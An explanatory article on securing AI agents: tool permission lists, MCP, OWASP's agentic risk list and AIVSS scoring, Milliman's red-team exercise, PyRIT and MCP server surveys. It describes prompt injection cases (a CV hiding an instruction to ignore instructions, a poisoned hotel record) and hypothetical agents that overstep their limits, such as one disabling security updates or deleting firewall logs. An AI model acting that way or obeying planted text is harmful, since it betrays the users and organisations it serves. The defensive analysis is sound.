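# Assessing AI agents for vulnerabilities and deciding which tools they may use

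## What agents, tools and permission lists are

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can choose actions and carry them out through tools. A tool is anything the software can do at the model's request, such as running a command, opening a file, querying a database or sending an email. Because these actions have effects outside the conversation, organisations that use agents assess each one for ways that someone could mislead it or that it could overstep. They also list the tools, actions and network destinations that it may or may not use.

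### How an agent acts

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. The software sends the model this request and descriptions of the available tools. The model responds with a tool call, which is structured text containing a tool's name and the values (parameters) to pass to it. The first call might be to search the mail for the name of the event. The call has no effect until the software runs it, using credentials that the user or the organisation has provided. The software then adds the search results to the text that the model reads. The model proposes another call, perhaps to open one of the messages, and the process repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call.

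An agent's model only proposes actions, which other software executes. Anyone who wants to control the agent can therefore train or instruct the model to propose different actions, or add a check to the software that executes them. Anthropic explains in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that instructions in a prompt shape what the model tries to do, but the program enforces the permission rules whatever the instructions are. Christodorescu and colleagues give two reasons for adding a check to the software. A model that correctly refuses 99% of the time still fails 1% of the time, which an attacker can exploit, and nobody can prove in advance that a model will always follow a policy.

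### The Model Context Protocol

Some tools are part of the agent's own software, but many others come from separate programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications find and call tools. Anthropic introduced MCP in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year.

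A program that offers tools in this way is called an MCP server. It can run in a data centre or on the user's laptop. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives an example of each: a server for the local file system runs on the user's machine, and one for the error-monitoring service Sentry runs on Sentry's platform.

The protocol's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes a simpler case, a server whose only tool looks up the weather. The agent's software requests the server's list of tools. The server returns the tool's name (get_weather), a one-line description and the one parameter it requires, the location. When the user asks about New York, the model proposes a call to get_weather for "New York", the software forwards the call, and the server returns 72°F and partly cloudy. A database server works the same way, but its tool runs queries, which can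 do much more damage.

When an agent connects to several servers, its software usually gathers all their tools into one registry for the model to choose from, so tools from a stranger's server are listed alongside tools from the company's own. The registry can also change, because the specification lets a server alter its set of tools over time, and the server notifies only applications that have asked for such notices. Under the specification, a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but in standards "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. The protocol also doesn't prescribe how to involve the user.

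Servers need their own access controls, even when the agent's software keeps a permission list. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server accepts requests from any program that can send them, and that hiding a tool from some users does not stop them from calling it. Some public servers have weaknesses of this sort.

### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist specifies what an agent may use, and the software blocks everything else. With a blocklist, which some products call a denylist, the agent may use anything that isn't on the list.

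Suppose an organisation has reviewed an office agent's three tools, which read mail, search files and send mail. The operator of the file server then adds a fourth tool, which creates public links to documents and which nobody in the organisation has reviewed. If the organisation keeps an allowlist of the three tools, the software refuses every call to the fourth until somebody reviews it and adds it to the list. With a blocklist, the agent can use the fourth tool at once, because a blocklist can cover only the dangers that somebody has already thought of.

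Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed default refusal among their principles for protecting computer systems in 1975, long before there were AI agents. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reproduces their paper for students. They argued that default refusal makes mistakes easier to notice. Leaving a necessary tool off an allowlist stops the work, so the mistake is soon found, whereas a dangerous tool left off a blocklist may go unnoticed for months because everything keeps working.

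Allowlists also go wrong, mostly because they become outdated. The Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn in joint guidance that an outdated list can leave an agent with access that nobody now intends it to have. They also describe systems that check permissions only at start-up and then keep relying on the result. A tool can change while keeping its name, which is presumably why the agencies recommend listing approved versions as well as approved tools, and verifying them regularly.

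In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The office agent should therefore have neither the fourth tool nor any other tool that its current job doesn't require. For example, it doesn't need to send mail if today's job is to find a contract.

Combining tools can also create a risk that reviewing them one at a time will not reveal. In a post on tools' self-descriptions, Model Context Protocol (2026) discusses what the developer Simon Willison named the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read instructions planted by a stranger, follow them, and send private data out. The office agent already has all three with its original,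 fully reviewed tools. Searching files and reading mail are each fairly harmless alone, but an ordinary allowlist approves tools separately, so it does not account for the risk of using them together.

### When a permission and a block conflict

Most organisations end up with both rules that permit actions and rules that block them, and these sometimes contradict each other. Usually, the block takes precedence. Anthropic's Claude Code first checks the rules that refuse an action, then those that require a permission prompt (a request that a person approve the action), then those that permit it, and it applies the first rule that matches. A block therefore overrides even a narrower permission. If one rule blocks every command for Amazon's cloud service, a second rule that permits only the command for listing stored files has no effect. This lets an administrator enforce a central block without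 anyone having to read through all the permissions that individual users have written.

A block usually overrides a permission, but this can vary even within one product. In its advice on Claude Code, the University of Vermont points out that a permission to read overrides a block on reading in the file settings for the sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach), so users can widen their own access.

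### The levels at which a list can apply

A rule can be coarse or fine. The table shows five levels, with examples for an agent that does office work and some programming.

| Level | Example of a rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Permit every tool from the company's file server | Tools that the server adds later |
| Tool | Permit searching files, refuse sending mail | Any use of a permitted tool |
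| Parameters of a call | Refuse mail to recipients outside the company | Values that the rule does not examine |
| Command | Permit saving a code change locally, refuse publishing it | The same action in a differently written command |
| Network destination | Permit connections to one named site | What the agent sends to that site |

The first row brings back the problem of the fourth tool. An organisation that permits a whole server has an allowlist of servers but no list of permitted tools on that server, so the agent may use any tool the operator adds.

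Finer rules take more work to write and can seem more precise than they are. Claude Code lets users deny a call based on the value of one parameter, but not allow one on that basis, because one acceptable value does not establish that the whole call is safe. Command rules match the text of the command the model writes, but a differently written command can run the same program, so Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program".

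Rules at one level also fail to cover another. If an organisation restricts an agent's web-reading tool to a single site, an agent that can run commands may still reach other sites, because some commands can open network connections. For restrictions that must always hold, Anthropic directs users to the sandbox, which limits file and outbound network access regardless of how the model phrases its requests.

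### Why agents are harder to govern than ordinary software

Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An ordinary phone app does a fixed set of things. Its developer declares the permissions it needs, the user sees them at installation, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An analyst has no such program to read for an agent. Suppose a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, that the work is done. The least-privilege policy for this task lets the agent open that issue and write in the comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user typed the request, and if the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes again. The software could wipe the agent's working text and start again with a new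 policy, which is secure but discards what the agent has learned so far.

The next difficulty is that language models do not separate commands from data. A model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, whether that text came from its user or from a stranger. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the problem by comparing it with an older attack on databases. In that attack, someone types a database command into a form that expects ordinary data, and the database executes it. Programmers know how to prevent this, because a database can keep commands and data strictly apart.

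In a prompt injection attack, somebody exploits this by planting text in material the agent reads, to steer it away from its user's instructions. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model may well comply. Developers can reduce the risk by training models to give less weight to such instructions or by marking outside text as data. But David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for injection attacks on databases.

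Part of the problem, according to Christodorescu and colleagues, is that agents are supposed to pick up instructions as they work. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on a second one and helpfully summarise both. A tool's description is also outside text, and it has to change the agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. A filter that removed every outside instruction would remove these useful ones too.

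Another question is whose authority the agent uses. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a story in *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988). Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, gave its compiler (a program that translates code into a form the machine can run) permission to write in the compiler's home directory, where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no authority to overwrite it, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

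Every component did what its programmers intended. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler had authority from two parties and no way to keep the two apart. Hardy leaves it to the reader to show that access lists do not solve the problem. They fail because the compiler was on the list. Hardy's remedy was the "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, but could not give it one for the billing records because they did not have one.

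Like the compiler, an agent with an employee's or a company's credentials may use its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has broad permission to write files. An insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting the evidence in the logs.

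David C regards language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and wants software outside the model to provide the safeguards by limiting what the system can do. David C finds attractive a rule that came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, which says that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the office agent from searching the company's files once it had opened an email from a stranger, and answering outside mail from those files is a large part of what people want such an agent for.

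### Where harm comes from

A permission check handles a forbidden call the same way regardless of its cause. An assessment has to examine the causes, and prompt injection is only the best known.

Tool descriptions can also mislead. The model chooses tools largely by reading their providers' descriptions, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners report that models pick tools with persuasive descriptions more often. They also warn of malicious tools published under names similar to those of legitimate ones. MCP lets a server label a tool as read-only, but according to Model Context Protocol, a server can falsely attach that label to a tool that deletes files. Under the specification, applications should distrust such labels unless they trust the server.

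An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. For example, if a user's request to clean up old files is ambiguous, the agent may delete some that the user wanted to keep. Models also fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions, and an agent may act on one. Least privilege helps because, as Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in 1975, it limits the damage from an accident or error.

An agent can also understand its task but exceed its instructions while doing it. The agencies give the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause restarts. This achieves the stated goal but defeats its purpose. In July 2026, agents being tested acted on real systems that belonged to outsiders.

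## Assessing an agent with the OWASP risk list and severity score

A security assessment looks for these causes of harm in a particular agent, ideally before anyone relies on it. As in ordinary software security, assessors take an inventory, work out who could attack and how, run tests, score the findings, fix the problems and test again. Each step changes when the software contains a language model.

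### The steps of an assessment

For an ordinary program, the inventory lists components and their versions. For an agent, the team also records every tool and credential the agent can use, and whatever it remembers between sessions. Some organisations can't complete this inventory because they don't know which agents they have. When OWASP (2025), a non-profit that publishes software security standards, announced its list of agent risks, the list's co-lead Keren Katz said that companies often do not realise that agents are running in their environments. VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* adds that organisations need to know which agent owns which credential and who can shut the agent down.

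The next step is a threat model, an account of who might attack, by what route, and what they could reach. Attackers get into an ordinary web application mainly through its forms and network interfaces, but any text an agent reads is a possible route. The threat model for the previous section's office agent therefore has to include incoming mail, file contents and tool descriptions. OWASP suggests in AIVSS, its scoring document for agents, that teams work through MAESTRO, a seven-layer reference model that runs from the language model and its data up to outside tools and servers. It also asks them to assess tools and agents both individually and in combination.

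Testing an agent usually means red teaming, which is attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Testers hold conversations with the agent, plant misleading documents for it to find, and repeat their attempts because the same input can produce different behaviour. They still need to run conventional security tests. *Securing AI agents* (2026), a white paper from the consulting firm Milliman, recounts how an autonomous AI agent broke into McKinsey's internal AI platform in February 2026 and extracted 46.5 million chat messages in less than two hours. The platform had 22 network interfaces that required no login, and behind them it was vulnerable to SQL injection, the decades-old database attack that David C compared with prompt injection.

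Agents differ most from ordinary programs in how they are repaired. A developer can patch a faulty line in an ordinary program, but there is no such line to fix when a model has followed a planted instruction. OWASP therefore advises teams to limit what the agent can do by reducing its autonomy, tools or memory, or by adding human oversight. In practice, teams often respond to an assessment by removing some of the agent's permissions.

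After the repair, the team tests again, and it repeats the assessment whenever somebody adds a tool, a model, a memory store or another agent. OWASP also recommends reassessing at regular intervals and when new kinds of attack appear. While ordinary software mostly behaves the same until somebody changes it, an agent's behaviour can change without any action by the organisation that uses it, because the provider has updated the model or the operator of an MCP server has rewritten a tool's description.

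### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The threat model needs a list of things that can go wrong, and OWASP published one in December 2025. Its ten entries have codes from ASI01 to ASI10. The definitions below paraphrase Milliman's.

| Code | Risk | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent goal hijack | Planted or injected text changes what the agent is trying to do. |
| ASI02 | Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way. |
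| ASI03 | Identity and privilege abuse | The agent uses inherited credentials or borrowed trust to gain access that nobody granted. |
| ASI04 | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker has tampered with a plugin, registry, update or agent from a third party. |
| ASI05 | Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or runs executes where it should not. |
| ASI06 | Memory and context poisoning | Somebody corrupts the agent's memory or a database it searches, which biases later answers. |
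| ASI07 | Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents that don't properly verify the sender. |
| ASI08 | Cascading failures | One fault spreads through connected agents and tools. |
| ASI09 | Human-agent trust exploitation | False authority or emotional pressure leads a person to approve something unsafe. |
| ASI10 | Rogue agents | An agent drifts, or an attacker takes it over, and it acts far outside its intended scope. |

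The entries overlap. If a stranger emails the office agent and persuades it to send out a contract, the stranger has hijacked the agent's goal (ASI01), and the agent has misused its mail tool (ASI02) and an employee's credentials (ASI03). The list is therefore better for checking that the testers have not forgotten anything than for counting problems.

Tool misuse is hard to detect because each call may be valid. The agent has permission to use the tool, the parameters have the right form, and the tool does what its makers intended. OWASP gives the example of an agent that mistakes a request to clear a cache for a request to delete the root directory, which holds everything on the machine. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs as causes. OWASP (2025) links its tool misuse entry to an incident with Amazon Q,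 Amazon's AI assistant, and describes agents that used legitimate tools destructively.

An assessor must therefore check more than whether a tool is safe. OWASP's scoring document divides the problem into how the agent selects a tool, how it uses the tool, and how people supervise that use. An agent can select an impostor tool, use a file-writing tool to overwrite system files, or call an expensive service repeatedly until it fails. Supervision fails if nobody logs the calls, or if the only way to stop the agent is a software command the agent can ignore. OWASP wants a shutdown mechanism that works independently of the agent.

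Identity and privilege abuse is the confused deputy problem from Hardy's story, made harder because an agent's identity can change as it works. An agent may act under its own account for one task, under a user's for the next, and under an administrator's when it needs to install something. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an agent retains administrative credentials from an earlier session and continues to perform privileged actions without extra scrutiny. A tester can test for this by temporarily raising the agent's role, lowering it again, and checking whether the agent can still do what only the higher role allows.

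In a December 2025 OWASP survey, contributors to the scoring project ranked access control failures as the most severe agent risk. The scoring document has its own list of ten core risks, which puts tool misuse first and only loosely matches the Top 10. For example, it has no separate entry for rogue agents, which OWASP treats in this document as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement.

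### How the severity score works

After testing, the team has to decide which findings to fix first. For ordinary software, most teams start from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw from 0 to 10. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), states that CVSS measures severity and "is not a measure of risk". The base score depends on how difficult the flaw is to exploit and how much damage follows. Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains that an assessor rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the flawed system and once for other systems it affects.

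OWASP objects that the same flaw matters more in an agent. Suppose a program that only displays reports has a database flaw that rates 8.0. If an agent that could read the database, interpret what it found and email the results to a competitor had the same flaw, the damage could be far greater. AIVSS adds points for this added risk. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the newest version to 19 March 2026.

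The assessor first calculates the CVSS 4.0 score, then rates ten properties at 0, 0.5 or 1. The right-hand column of the table shows OWASP's ratings for an example in which an attacker gradually shifts a long-running online assistant's goal through conversation. The assistant starts giving inaccurate results, and the monitoring doesn't detect this.

| Property | Full point if the agent ... | Rating in the example |
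|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | acts in production or critical systems without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | has broad tools with high authority | 0 |
| Language | plans and uses tools directly from natural-language prompts | 1 |
| Context | acts on broad signals from its environment | 1 |
| Non-determinism | varies widely in what it does, with weak guards | 1 |
| Opacity | leaves no way to trace why it acted | 1 |
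| Persistence | keeps long-term memory across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | works in complex arrangements with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | can alter its tools or control flow, or write and run code | 1 |
| **Sum** | | **6.5** |

Two formulas then produce the score:

uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of properties ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

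AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.50 if nobody knows of an exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. Assessors use OWASP's defaults, 0.97 for the threat multiplier and 1.00 for the mitigation factor, unless they have evidence for other values. OWASP's example uses both defaults.

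The example has a CVSS score of only 2.1. The attack takes skill and a long dialogue, and it produces some wrong answers but no major leak or outage. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The gap between the CVSS score and the maximum is 10 − 2.1 = 7.9.
2. The properties fill 6.5 ÷ 10 = 0.65 of that gap, before the threat multiplier.
3. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98.
4. The sum is 2.1 + 4.98 = 7.08, which the mitigation factor of 1.00 leaves unchanged.
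5. Rounded to one decimal place, the score is 7.1.

AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS: Low up to 3.9, Medium from 4.0, High from 7.0 and Critical from 9.0. The flaw has therefore moved from Low to High, and most of its score comes from the kind of agent it is in.

### How much the score depends on judgement

Every input to these formulas is a judgement to some degree, and the example scores just above the line between Medium and High. The self-modification rating is the most open to dispute. Under OWASP's definitions, an agent gets half a point if it can change only its prompts or configuration, and a full point if it can alter its tools or control flow or run code. OWASP gave the assistant the full point because it "updates its own goal state". A stricter reader would give it 0.5, which lowers the score to 6.7, or Medium.

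The next table shows the results of changing one input at a time, for this example and for OWASP's example of tool misuse. In the tool misuse example, an attacker injects instructions into an agent that can generate code on internal systems. The CVSS score is 9.4, and the scores for the agent's properties add up to 9.0.

| Change | Goal manipulation | Tool misuse |
|---|---|---|
| None (OWASP's ratings) | 7.1, High | 9.9, Critical |
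| Self-modification half a point lower | 6.7, Medium | 9.9, Critical |
| No known exploit | 4.7, Medium | 9.7, Critical |
| Partial safeguards | 5.9, Medium | 8.2, High |
| Strong safeguards | 4.7, Medium | 6.6, Medium |

The ten agent properties have little effect on the AIVSS score when the CVSS score is already high. A CVSS score of 9.4 leaves only 0.6 points to add, so the tool misuse example would be Critical even if the assessor rated all ten properties at zero. The properties have the most effect on flaws with low CVSS scores. If they add up to 8 and the other inputs stay at their defaults, a flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets an AIVSS score of 7.8, which is High.

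The mitigation factor affects the score most, because it multiplies the whole sum. An assessor who judges the safeguards to be strong caps every finding at 6.7, and even partial safeguards rule out a Critical score. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the result, but strong safeguards lower the tool misuse example from 9.4 to 6.6. OWASP requires evidence that safeguards work under realistic conditions before anyone uses the 0.67 factor for strong safeguards, and it calls the figure provisional. Still, this rating deserves more scrutiny than all ten properties, especially when the people who built the safeguards assign it.

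The severity score also counts some factors twice. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development systems raises the CVSS score, which already covers damage to other systems. The same connection then gives the agent a full point for tools and another for working with other agents.

With its default values, AIVSS pushes most scores towards the top of the scale. OWASP scored ten examples, one for each of its core risks. CVSS alone rates three as Critical, three as High, three as Medium and one as Low, while AIVSS rates seven as Critical and three as High. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so the seven Critical examples would tie, giving a team little help in choosing which to repair first. OWASP also warns against averaging scores, because the step from 5 to 6 need not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10.

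The breakdown is probably more useful than the total. In the goal manipulation example, it shows that the assistant has long-term memory and that nobody can trace its reasoning. Limiting its memory to the current session would take half a point off persistence and lower the total score to 6.7, even without a way to stop the manipulation itself.

### Milliman's test of its own agent

In August 2026, Milliman published the results of a red-team exercise on an agent it had built for the purpose, a fictional travel assistant for Cornwall, England. A language model instructed to act as a filter checked that each request was about travel there. A supervising component then split the request into tasks and sent each one to a tool, such as a weather service or a hotel database.

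The attackers came from DeepKeep, an Israeli AI security company. An automated agent ran attacks at scale, and DeepKeep's researchers carried out the more difficult, multi-turn attacks by hand. They used only the public interface and had no access to the code. They tried to get the target agent to go outside its Cornwall remit, break its own rules and leak internal information.

All three worked. Milliman lists nine findings, including these:

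- The agent revealed the database query and internal calls it had used.
- It gave out booking details of a supposed third party without verifying who was asking.
- It inserted fake records and added a column to the hotel table.
- One broad request set off so many tool calls that an outside service reached its usage limit.
- It confirmed a free night that nobody had authorised.

The filter failed because it checked the topic of a request and not its purpose. The agent refused to give a beef stew recipe when asked directly, but gave one when the request was part of a hotel booking.

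Milliman separately demonstrated another attack that even a better filter on users' messages would have missed. The owner of the cheapest and lowest-rated hotel in Newquay adds a false official notice to the hotel's own database record, claiming that the other hotels have lost their licences. Later, a different user asks which hotels are available, and the agent recommends only that one. This user's message contains nothing suspicious because the harmful text entered through the database, perhaps weeks earlier.

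The nine findings in Milliman's table are labelled with only six of the ten OWASP risks, which doesn't support its conclusion that attackers could get past the filter "across virtually the entire OWASP taxonomy". None is labelled as identity and privilege abuse, supply chain, communication between agents or cascading failure, though some of these may be hard to test on such a simple agent. The labels are also debatable. Milliman classifies the leak of booking details as memory poisoning, but it looks at least as much like a failure of access control.

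Milliman recommends safeguards on the user's input, the tool calls, and the output, along with continuous monitoring. For tool calls, an allowlist would name every tool the agent may use, and software would check the parameters and frequency of each call. Simpler measures would be enough for some of the findings. A booking assistant has no reason to add columns to a database, so its database account should not have that permission. This limit, an example of least privilege, would have blocked the request however persuasive the conversation was.

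Milliman tested a safeguard at only one of the four points, the user's input, where it tried DeepKeep's commercial firewall. The firewall missed 6% of attacks and wrongly blocked 4% of legitimate requests, both within Milliman's limit of 10%. These are decent figures for a filter, but DeepKeep sells the product, and Milliman doesn't report how many attacks or requests it tested. It also doesn't report the number of attempts behind any of the nine findings, so readers can't tell how reliably each weakness can be exploited.

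### What the testing tool PyRIT can and cannot observe

Automation makes it practical to repeat an attack hundreds of times. Microsoft's open-source PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit) is a widely used program for this. It sends a model hostile prompts from a prepared set, has another model score the replies, and logs everything. It can also run longer conversations in which an attacking model adapts to the target's answers.

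The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP's AI Exchange, assessed how well PyRIT meets the needs of agent testing. The evaluators set it up with OpenAI's GPT-4 as a target and measured it against the two groups' own guide, which covers twelve categories of threat. PyRIT handled prompts, conversations, scoring and logging well, and a team can run it automatically whenever a developer changes the model or its instructions. In figures best read as expert judgements, the Alliance put PyRIT's coverage at 95% or more for this core work, 80% for prompt-level agent attacks, and 40% for how a whole agent system behaves.

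The 40% reflects a basic limit of PyRIT, which scores what the model writes and does not observe which tools the agent calls. If an agent replies that it will disable the firewall, PyRIT can record and score the sentence but can't establish whether the agent did it. The agent may never have taken the action it announced. It may also have made the call and then politely refused in its reply, and a test of the text alone would count that as a successful refusal. PyRIT also doesn't track an agent's internal state and can't test how several agents work together.

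Milliman's exercise raises the same question, because Milliman based its finding about the free night on the agent's confirmation and doesn't report a changed booking. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) recommends connecting the agent to software that records its tool calls, then comparing those records with what the agent said it did. This requires logs, which is one reason OWASP counts missing logs as a security risk in its own right.

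PyRIT also needs experienced users. It has no official attack library, many models refuse to write hostile prompts for it, and the results vary with the models used for attacking and scoring. It does not test for network intrusion or missing logins, so it would not have found the flaw at McKinsey.

### Why results are rates

A conventional software test usually gives the same pass or fail result every time, but an agent may refuse a harmful request nine times and comply on the tenth. Because a single refusal proves very little, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends reporting how often the agent refuses, how often an attack succeeds and how often the response is ambiguous.

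If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of failure, p, the chance of seeing no failure in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an agent that fails 5% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure in ten attempts is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so a team that tries the attack ten times will more often than not miss the weakness.

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the team needs to make n attempts, where (1 − p)ⁿ is below 0.05 and p is the failure rate per attempt. A 5% failure rate requires 59 attempts.

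| Failure rate | Chance that ten attempts miss it | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 14 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

By the same calculation, a team that sees no failures in 59 attempts can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 5%, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero. With a failure rate of 1%, more than half of such tests would show no failures.

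Retesting has the same problem. Suppose a team finds a weakness that works 5% of the time, changes the agent's instructions and runs the attack ten more times without a failure. Even if the change did nothing, the team had a 60% chance of getting that result. To show that a repair has reduced the rate from 5% to 2%, the team needs roughly 600 attempts before the change and 600 after, by the usual statistical standards. Removing a permission is much easier to verify, because the software either refuses the call or doesn't.

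Real attempts are not fully independent. Testing one prompt fifty-nine times shows how reliably the agent resists that prompt, but provides very little information about how it handles a differently worded one. Attackers also don't pick their attempts at random, since they learn from each refusal. If each attempt had a separate 6% chance of getting past DeepKeep's firewall, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding within twelve tries. If the firewall instead always misses the same 6% of attacks, an attacker who finds one of them can reuse it every time.

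## Surveys of public MCP servers and the protocol's own checks

Milliman tested an agent it had built. An organisation that connects its agents to outside tools also has to judge MCP servers that strangers built, and public registries (online catalogues of servers) list thousands of them. Several security firms have surveyed these servers, and MCP's maintainers have added rules about who may connect to a server.

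### OX Security's survey of three registries

In September 2026, the security firm OX Security published the report *15,465 MCP Servers, 0 Governance*. Muncaster (2026) reports in *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* that OX analysed the listings in three public registries: the official MCP registry, GitHub's registry and the marketplace of the coding agent Cline. The firm found 5,095 different hostnames (internet addresses in words, such as files.example.com). There are fewer hostnames than servers, presumably because many servers run on the user's own machine and others share a host or appear in more than one registry.

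Before connecting to a server by name, a computer looks up the hostname's numerical address, which is called resolving the name. Nearly 16% of the hostnames, or about 800, resolved to addresses outside the United States, in countries including Russia and China. More than 2%, or over 100, no longer resolved, and some of those names were for sale.

OX is concerned that a company can keep its own cloud systems in one country while its agents connect to servers elsewhere, because MCP has no concept of a region. This matters to organisations that are legally required to keep data in a particular place. The 16% figure is a weak measure of danger, since a server abroad may be safe, and American servers are foreign to a German company. A server's IP address also doesn't reveal where the operator stores the data.

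The dead addresses are much rarer, but they are a bigger problem for anyone who keeps an allowlist. Suppose a company reviews the office agent's file server and adds its hostname to the list. The operator later goes out of business and stops paying for the domain. The tool stops working, people find another one, and nobody removes the old entry. If a stranger then buys the domain and runs an MCP server at the same hostname, the allowlist permits the connection, even though the company reviewed a different operator. The stranger can write new tool descriptions for the model to read and receives whatever the agent sends.

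This is an example of the outdated lists that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about. Regularly checking that every listed name still resolves will catch an abandoned one, but only until somebody buys it and it resolves again. The company therefore needs to delete dead entries promptly and review any server that comes back.

### What the surveys can and cannot show

Backslash Security, another security firm, published a survey in June 2025. Naamnih and Ginzburg (2025), in *Threat Research*, explain that the firm analysed the code of thousands of publicly available servers that run on the user's own machine. Muncaster gives the total as 7,000. Hundreds of the servers were open to anyone on the same local network, a weakness that Backslash named "NeighborJack". Around 70, or 1%, had severe flaws such as unchecked input and excessive permissions.

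These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the maintainers have since revised the protocol twice. The two surveys also can't show a trend, because Backslash read the code of local servers, while OX's hostname figures cover remote servers and don't measure the quality of their code.

Finding flaws in code on this scale is also error-prone. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* covers about 19,000 servers, and its AI agent initially reported 17,558 vulnerabilities. A second agent removed obvious hallucinations, leaving just over 15,000. The researchers then gave a random sample of 2,287 to a third agent, built on a different model. It accepted only 438 (19%), and people reviewed those by hand. If the sample was representative, the third agent would have accepted about a sixth as many vulnerabilities as the first agent reported, though it may have rejected some real flaws.

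*Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Li and Gao, 2025) examines the interactions and trust relationships among servers, six registries and four AI applications (Cursor, Windsurf, Claude Desktop and Cline). OX Security submitted a malicious server to 11 marketplaces, and nine accepted it. Only GitHub's managed registry blocked the submission. A listing is therefore poor evidence that anyone has reviewed a server, although users may assume someone has. OX advises organisations to approve registries as well as servers.

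A listing also doesn't show that anybody uses the server, so a count of flawed listings gives a server with no users the same weight as one with a million. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* gets somewhat closer to measuring real exposure. It scanned for servers that strangers can reach over the internet and recorded which tools each one declared, without running any of them. This shows that a server is running and what it offers, but not who depends on it or whether a stranger's call would succeed.

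The firms behind these surveys sell security products, so they benefit from alarming totals. The "0 Governance" in OX's title goes well beyond its evidence. Apart from a small test of an "always allow" permission in Claude Code, the findings that Muncaster reports come from public listings, which don't include information on how any company governs its agents. An organisation would learn more from an inventory of the servers its own agents connect to than from any of these percentages.

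### The dispute over running commands

In April 2026, five months before its registry survey, OX Security accused MCP itself of a serious flaw. The accusation concerns servers on the user's own machine, which communicate with the AI application through STDIO (standard input and output). The application starts such a server by running a command from its configuration, and most developers use MCP's official software kits for this. An outsider who can influence that command can choose what runs on the machine.

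OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls this a systemic vulnerability caused by a design choice by Anthropic. By its count, the problem affects kits with more than 150 million downloads and exposes up to 200,000 servers. These numbers are best read as upper limits, because one installation can account for many downloads and an application built with a kit is vulnerable only if an outsider can influence the commands it runs.

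Anthropic called the behaviour expected and did not change the kits' design. *MCP's Security Crisis Is Architectural, Not Accidental*, published on getcommit.dev, quotes the company as saying "we believe that this design does represent a secure default".

A reasonable argument for Anthropic's position is that a kit that starts local servers has to run commands, and it can't distinguish a user's commands from an attacker's. The application is in a better position to do so, and some applications handle this well. In OX Security's tests, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot displayed an explicit warning, while the coding tool Windsurf let an attack run without a click from the user.

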